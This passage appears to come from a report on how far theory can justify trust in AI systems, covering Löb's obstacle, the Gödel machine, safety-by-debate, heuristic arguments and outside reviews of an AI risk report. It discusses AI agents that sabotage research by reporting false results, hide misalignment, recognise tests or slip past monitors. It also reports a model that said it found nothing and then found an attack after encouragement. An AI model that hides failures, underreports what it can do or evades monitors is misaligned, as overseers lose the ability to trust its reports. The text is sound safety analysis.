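A time limit restores a weaker form of the guarantee. If the reviewer tests each of a fixed number of updates for at most T steps, an update can no longer run the reviewer and then do the opposite, because running the reviewer takes more than T steps. But the reviewer then guarantees improvement only in what a system can do within T steps.

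Moser and colleagues show how that can go wrong without any trickery. Suppose a system solves 100 tasks correctly but too slowly for the reviewer's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it solve one more task within the limit but fail another completely. After 50 updates, its score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from 100 to 50. The reviewer was correct by its own measure to accept every update. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

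### What an agent can prove about its successor

An AI system might try to prove that its replacement is trustworthy, instead of testing it. The original system usually can't predict everything a more capable replacement will do, because the replacement will find actions the original would not have thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the goal as trusting a future self to pursue one's aims without knowing exactly what it will do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares named this Vingean reflection in 2015.

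Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof, in a formal system S, that the action achieves its goal. It wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. To approve the successor for every situation, the agent has to prove this in S:

> For every action b, if S proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.

This looks obvious to anyone who trusts S. But Löb's theorem, published in 1955, applies to every formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs:

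> If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ.

Unless S can already prove a statement φ, it can't prove that its own proofs of φ would be reliable. If the agent could prove the general statement about its successor, S would also prove that every action achieves the goal, including doing nothing. A reliable S can't prove this, so the agent would have to examine the successor's actions one by one, which is the work it wanted to delegate.

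The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if S proves ψ, then φ is true". Kurt Gödel's methods allow such a sentence to refer to itself. Assume that S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true". The argument then has four steps:

1. If S proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves "S proves ψ". Together with ψ, this gives a proof of φ.
2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves ψ, then S proves φ".
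3. Combining step 2 with the assumption, S proves "if S proves ψ, then φ is true".
4. The statement in step 3 is ψ, so S has proved ψ. By step 1, S also proves φ.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. These agents approve the construction of similar agents in a repeating pattern. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft of the paper.

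### Ways around the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. For example, S1 might be S0 plus the assumption that everything S0 proves is true, S2 might add the same assumption about S1, and so on. An agent that uses S10 can trust a successor that uses S9, but after ten generations the last agent uses S0 and can't approve anyone. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless sequences of agents whose reasoning never falls below a chosen strength. The paper also suggests letting the successor think but not act, which in practice could mean restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

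An agent that trusts its successor for no reason fails differently. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Every day it trusts that it will press the button later, so it never does. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox.

Changing the logic is another possibility. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics of knowledge and belief commonly used to model agents become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two alternatives that avoid this inconsistency.

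An agent can also give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch the conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results, would keep their properties over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) also describes it as plausible that a system that makes revisable estimates could trust itself. Such a system could change its estimate when it learns that a good argument for some conclusion exists, before it has seen the argument.

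The best-known reasoner of this kind comes from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016). It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and the reasoner must set them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a reasoner that meets this requirement comes to trust its future self. If it learns that its later estimate for a statement will be above 90%, its present estimate also rises to about 90% or more.

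This avoids the contradiction from Löb's theorem, but it is far from certifying a real AI system. The results describe what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the published algorithm is much too slow to use. They also concern beliefs about mathematics, and a successor with accurate beliefs can still have harmful goals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

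The obstacle doesn't affect guarantees like the one for Ana's gate, which don't depend on the successor's reasoning.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how one part of the program searches for a proof while another part continues to make ordinary decisions. If the search succeeds, the machine switches to the new code.

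The machine therefore doesn't need to prove in general that its successor's proofs are true. For example, it can approve a faster sorting routine because it can analyse that routine completely. But if a rewrite is useful only because the new version will later act on proofs the machine hasn't seen, the machine has to show that acting on those proofs will be beneficial, and Löb's theorem applies again.

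The design is sound if its axioms are true, but it can't be complete. Moser and colleagues prove that any fixed reviewer that accepts only proven improvements will miss infinitely many real ones. The machine's axioms must also include assumptions about its hardware and surroundings. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that the machine must choose prior probabilities for these, so its conclusions about the world are no more reliable than statistical ones. A machine with the wrong priors, or with a utility function that leaves out something people want, could prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

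### Which hopes the theorems end

The theorems rule out a universal checker, a program that could take any AI system and always determine correctly whether it is safe. They also rule out complete self-certification, in which a system proves from its own axioms that everything it proves, or everything an equally strong successor proves, is true. A superintelligence that runs on a computer is subject to the same limits, so it would have no perfect way to check its own successors.

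The impossibility theorems allow a proof about one particular system, a sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer, and a bound on the probability of failure. Where such guarantees are out of reach today, it is usually because verification takes too long or because nobody has a full specification of harm or a world model that covers all of an AI system's effects. Verifying even a finite neural network can take too long, since the problem is NP-complete. Engineers may never be able to prove that an AI system will run a power grid safely, but Rice's and Löb's theorems don't rule out such a proof.

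## How much theory would justify trust

No theorem forbids a guarantee for a particular AI system, but people still need grounds to believe one. Besides a valid proof, someone who relies on a guarantee needs a theory of the system that supplies three things:

1. A property that captures what people care about. "Deletes nothing outside scratch" is only a rough substitute for "loses nothing that Ana needs".
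2. A reason to think that the assumptions hold for this system, and not only for an idealised one.
3. A reason to think that they will go on holding as the system grows more capable.

Ana's gate needs hardly any theory, but researchers disagree about how much is necessary for a system that can plan, write code and persuade people. Some would require a complete science of agency, and others very little theory.

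### A science of agency first

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein proposed the most demanding course in a 2014 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. They argued that, before anyone builds a highly capable agent, researchers should understand how such an agent should model a world that contains it, choose between actions, estimate mathematical facts it has not had time to compute, and trust a successor, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. The agenda also covers how to make an agent accept correction and how to teach it what people value. This research is called agent foundations.

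Soares illustrates the reasoning with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No real machine could do this, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program had to approximate, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion. Nobody can yet write the equivalent program for an agent that safely does what people want, even for a computer with unlimited speed.

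Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) makes a similar case in a dialogue. Its characters live in a world that builds rockets but has never discovered Newton's mechanics. One studies how a cannonball could circle the Earth forever. Another objects that rockets are not cannonballs and that real flights have to deal with wind and engine trouble. The first answers that nobody knows which way to point a rocket to reach the Moon, even with a perfect engine and no wind.

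Newton's theory predicts, with simple arithmetic, how fast a cannonball must travel to orbit the Earth. Any object near the ground falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second, with no air to slow it, therefore never gets closer to the ground. No cannon of Newton's time came near that speed, but the calculation was right. The best reason to want a theory of agency is that one with the same reach would predict how a system behaves at levels of capability that nobody has tested.

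A theory of ideal agents applies to a neural network only if the network reasons in roughly the way the theory describes, whereas Newton's laws apply to every rocket. Developers don't design networks from such a theory, and nobody has shown that training produces a close match. There may also be no compact theory of agency. People can build useful machines without a theory of how they work, but this can be dangerous. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824, and many boilers exploded during that time.

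The other problem is time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement co-written by Soares and Yudkowsky, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and calls for an aggressive policy response. Soares and Yudkowsky are two of the leading advocates of putting theory first, and they evidently don't expect the theory to arrive soon enough by itself.

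### A theorem about perfect training

A less demanding strategy is to prove that a training method would produce a safe system if training worked perfectly, then argue informally that real training comes close enough. LawZero makes the case for its predictor this way, and the UK AI Security Institute has developed another version based on debate.

In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge about a question the judge couldn't answer alone. They narrow their disagreement to a point simple enough for the judge to settle. Proponents hope that lies will be harder to defend than the truth, because an equally capable opponent will expose them.

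A dishonest debater can sometimes win by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose she falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. If the rules require him to name the false step, he has to factor the number, which may be far too much work for any computer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

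Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims that would together establish it.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and argues that its estimate is too high or too low. The debaters then break down that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

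The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. He can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Even if the prover knows where the factor is, proving that another range contains none would raise the estimator's probability for that range by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win this game if the claim is true and has a stable argument. They also proved that the estimator can win if the claim is false, using about as much computing power as the prover. The second result matters for systems more capable than the people who check them, because the two debaters can grow more capable together while the judge stays the same.

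The theorem depends heavily on the argument being stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for its subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. The argument about ranges is unstable, because a doubt of 0.1% about each of 1,000 independent steps leaves only 37% confidence in the whole. An honest prover who used it for a number that really was prime could also lose, so she would need a different argument, with fewer steps or with steps that support one another. Nobody has shown that true claims of the kind people most need to check, such as "this program contains no back door", have stable arguments.

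The theorem also assumes that the judge answers the final questions correctly. If people misjudge even a small share of simple questions, a prover who chooses which subclaim to pursue can steer many debates towards those questions.

Even if the assumptions are true, the theorem establishes only that winning strategies exist. Whether a trained model uses them is a separate matter. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to bridge this gap for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The sketch rests on four claims:

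- **The agent has become good at the debate game.** Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model that never attempts the honest strategy, whether by chance or on purpose, won't learn it, so the argument needs some guarantee that the model explores enough.
- **An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.** The theorem supports this claim, if its assumptions hold for real questions and real judges.
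- **The agent won't become much less honest in use.** The developer would keep training it on debates about its current work.
- **The setting can tolerate some errors.** If 1% of 1,000 experimental results are false, a company that repeats its important experiments can probably cope. A single false answer about whether the next model is safe to release could be enough for a disaster.

The theorem therefore supports one of the four claims, and the other three need evidence about a particular model and its work. The sketch concludes that its argument is "not strong with current techniques", but researchers can use it to identify which experiments would strengthen the argument.

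*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work from a safety engineering perspective. In established industries, a safety case guides a system's design and use throughout its life, while alignment safety cases have mostly been written to justify a finished system at release. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train the agent and how to keep training it later.

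### Arguments that people can revise

Gross and colleagues' proofs about small transformers gave weak bounds when they had to allow for the worst combination of errors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, suggests replacing such proofs with heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate that new information can change.

The starting rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In symbols, the default estimate of the average of X × Y is the average of X times the average of Y. Mathematicians have long reasoned informally in this way about prime numbers. For example, they can estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. Treating the two members of each pair as independent gives a first estimate, and each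 connection between them then changes it:

| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond how common primes are | about 6,250 |
| If one number is odd, so is the other | about 12,500 |
| Divisibility by 3 | about 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | about 8,790 |
| Divisibility by every prime | about 8,250 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count, and nobody had to prove a bound on the remaining error.

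For a neural network, researchers might estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. They would start from rough statistics about the weights, then add the connections that training has created. They could also use the explanation to notice unusual cases. In the vault from "Eliciting latent knowledge", the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If a plan produced the same picture for a reason that the explanation didn't cover, the system could raise an alarm, even if no person had recognised the trick.

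This would work only if the important facts about a network have explanations short enough to check. Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), also from the Alignment Research Center, states that hope as a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which are programs that turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The question is whether any input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a one in 1,024 chance of giving such an output. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 of these inputs, and the chance that it has none is about 10 to the power −445.

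If a circuit does have none, its structure is presumably the reason. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program could check, while for 99% of random circuits the program would accept no explanation. A proof of the conjecture would suggest that surprising regularities in a computation have explanations that can be checked, but it would not provide a way to find them.

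Progress on real networks is at an early stage. The centre's 2026 method for estimating a network's average output without samples works for random, untrained networks. That year the centre also released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a challenge, because it couldn't yet fully explain some of them. Christiano and colleagues listed coherence conditions that a good method of heuristic estimation should satisfy, but knew of no method that satisfied them all.

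The more serious objection concerns the starting rule. A heuristic estimate of how often both of Ana's monitors miss a harmful action would stay at 0.01%, instead of rising to 0.25%, until someone noticed the obscure scripting language. The estimate would then be easy to correct, but the accident might already have happened. An AI system that supplied the arguments could also choose which connections to mention. In the table of primes, someone could stop at 6,250 to get a low figure or at 12,500 to get a high one, while giving only true considerations. Heuristic arguments require less of researchers than proofs do, but they produce an estimate rather than an upper bound.

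### Measurement and repair

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks much less theory would be enough. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so researchers can develop and test safety methods on today's models. Barak doubts that a method with no sign of working now will succeed later. People don't fully understand companies or large programs, but they already hold them to specifications, regulations and contracts.

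Barak's goal is "robust reasonable compliance". A model should follow its specification to the letter where it is clear, interpret it as ordinary people would where it isn't, and do both even when an adversary supplies part of the input. This answers the demand for a property that captures what people care about. It works like a legal system, which has detailed rules and relies on a jury's common sense to fill the gaps. Barak's rules would not be formal specifications that a verifier could check.

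Barak also puts detection ahead of prevention. An attacker needs only one success to get past a model's refusals, but has to avoid a monitor on every request. If a monitor has an independent 2% chance of flagging each request, someone who makes 300 requests has only a 0.2% chance of escaping notice. But the extra requests make no difference if the attacker has found a style of request that the monitor never flags. Detection also has to come early enough for someone to act on it.

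Barak uses aviation as an example of how safe a technology can become. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate from scratch would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines could collect that evidence because a crash kills a limited number of people and investigators can learn from it afterwards. Barak notes that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, and that AI developers don't have that long. AI can also go wrong in far more ways than an aircraft can.

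The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure the most important risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that we have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Without a theory that connects test scores to how models behave in use, more measurement may not help.

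Barak wants developers to be able to reach any required level of compliance by putting more resources into safety, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this or how to achieve compliance under attack. Barak's approach therefore also depends on further research, mostly in engineering. It suits harms that people can notice and repair, but offers much less protection against a system that can hide its failures or cause irreversible ones. Hatfield-Dodds prefers to ask directly what could go wrong, which has the same limit because people have to think of the failure first.

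### Bridges and digital signatures

Supporters of theory often appeal to older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 60, to below 0.4% per decade.

The first figure covers newly built bridges and the second is a general rate, so they aren't quite comparable. Theory was also only one of the changes, since steel replaced iron and inspections and building codes improved. Still, theory probably mattered a great deal, because engineers used it to decide which loads to calculate and which materials to test.

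Bridges are a favourable case, however, because everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up, engineers can measure the strength of steel, and no adversary is searching the design for weak points. Even so, the theory failed when designs moved beyond the conditions engineers had tested. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which was unusually slender for its length, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 64 kilometres per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for the way the wind would make such a light deck twist. They had no reason to think that assumptions well supported for earlier bridges would still hold for this one.

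Cryptography is a closer comparison because its designs have to withstand intelligent opponents. A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message. Cryptographers usually prove that anyone who could forge signatures quickly could also solve some mathematical problem quickly. They then assume that the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it, so the proof doesn't rule out forgery entirely.

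HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding how to turn one description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, into another description of the same lattice. The scheme had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

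Earlier work had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

The attack showed that breaking HAWK's particular lattice takes less computation than had been assumed. It did not refute a proof. The computation required still grows exponentially with the size of the key, other lattice schemes are unaffected, and the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

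The evidence for that number was that experts had looked for better attacks and not found one. The cryptographer Matthew Green observes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already knew. He adds that too few people have studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. The failure to find a better attack in two years of review therefore partly reflected how much effort people had put in.

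An AI system's failed search can also mislead people. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude answered that there was "nothing easy to find". After a few messages of encouragement, it found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Similarly, a model that reports no flaws in a safety argument may have missed some that it could find with more prompting.

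HAWK is nevertheless a good example of how to handle an assumption. Its designers had stated precisely what they assumed, invited attacks, and published a weakened version for people to practise on. The new attack broke that version in a few hours, so anyone could confirm that it worked. Nobody can yet publish a small challenge that would settle the main assumptions behind AI safety arguments, such as whether a model explored enough in training or whether dangerous predictors are rare. AI developers also have no setting comparable to key length, which cryptographers can increase to get a larger security margin.

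### What outside reviewers have accepted

Current practice is closest to Barak's approach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 argues, in eight main claims, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. One claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The report also argues that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

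*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that later claims in the argument depend on the claim about covert capabilities. If a model can't hide misalignment, searching for it and finding none is good evidence that there is none. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. If tests would catch 90% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If misaligned models are good at hiding and the tests would catch only 10% of them, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%.

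METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk in July 2026 was low, as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

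This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning is still informative, because limited capability is a reason to trust the current models but not their successors. Anthropic also acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

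METR's reviews of a different danger, that AI might make AI research move too fast for people to manage, follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but found its evidence "inadequate to establish this". By November, METR's reviewers had seen extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
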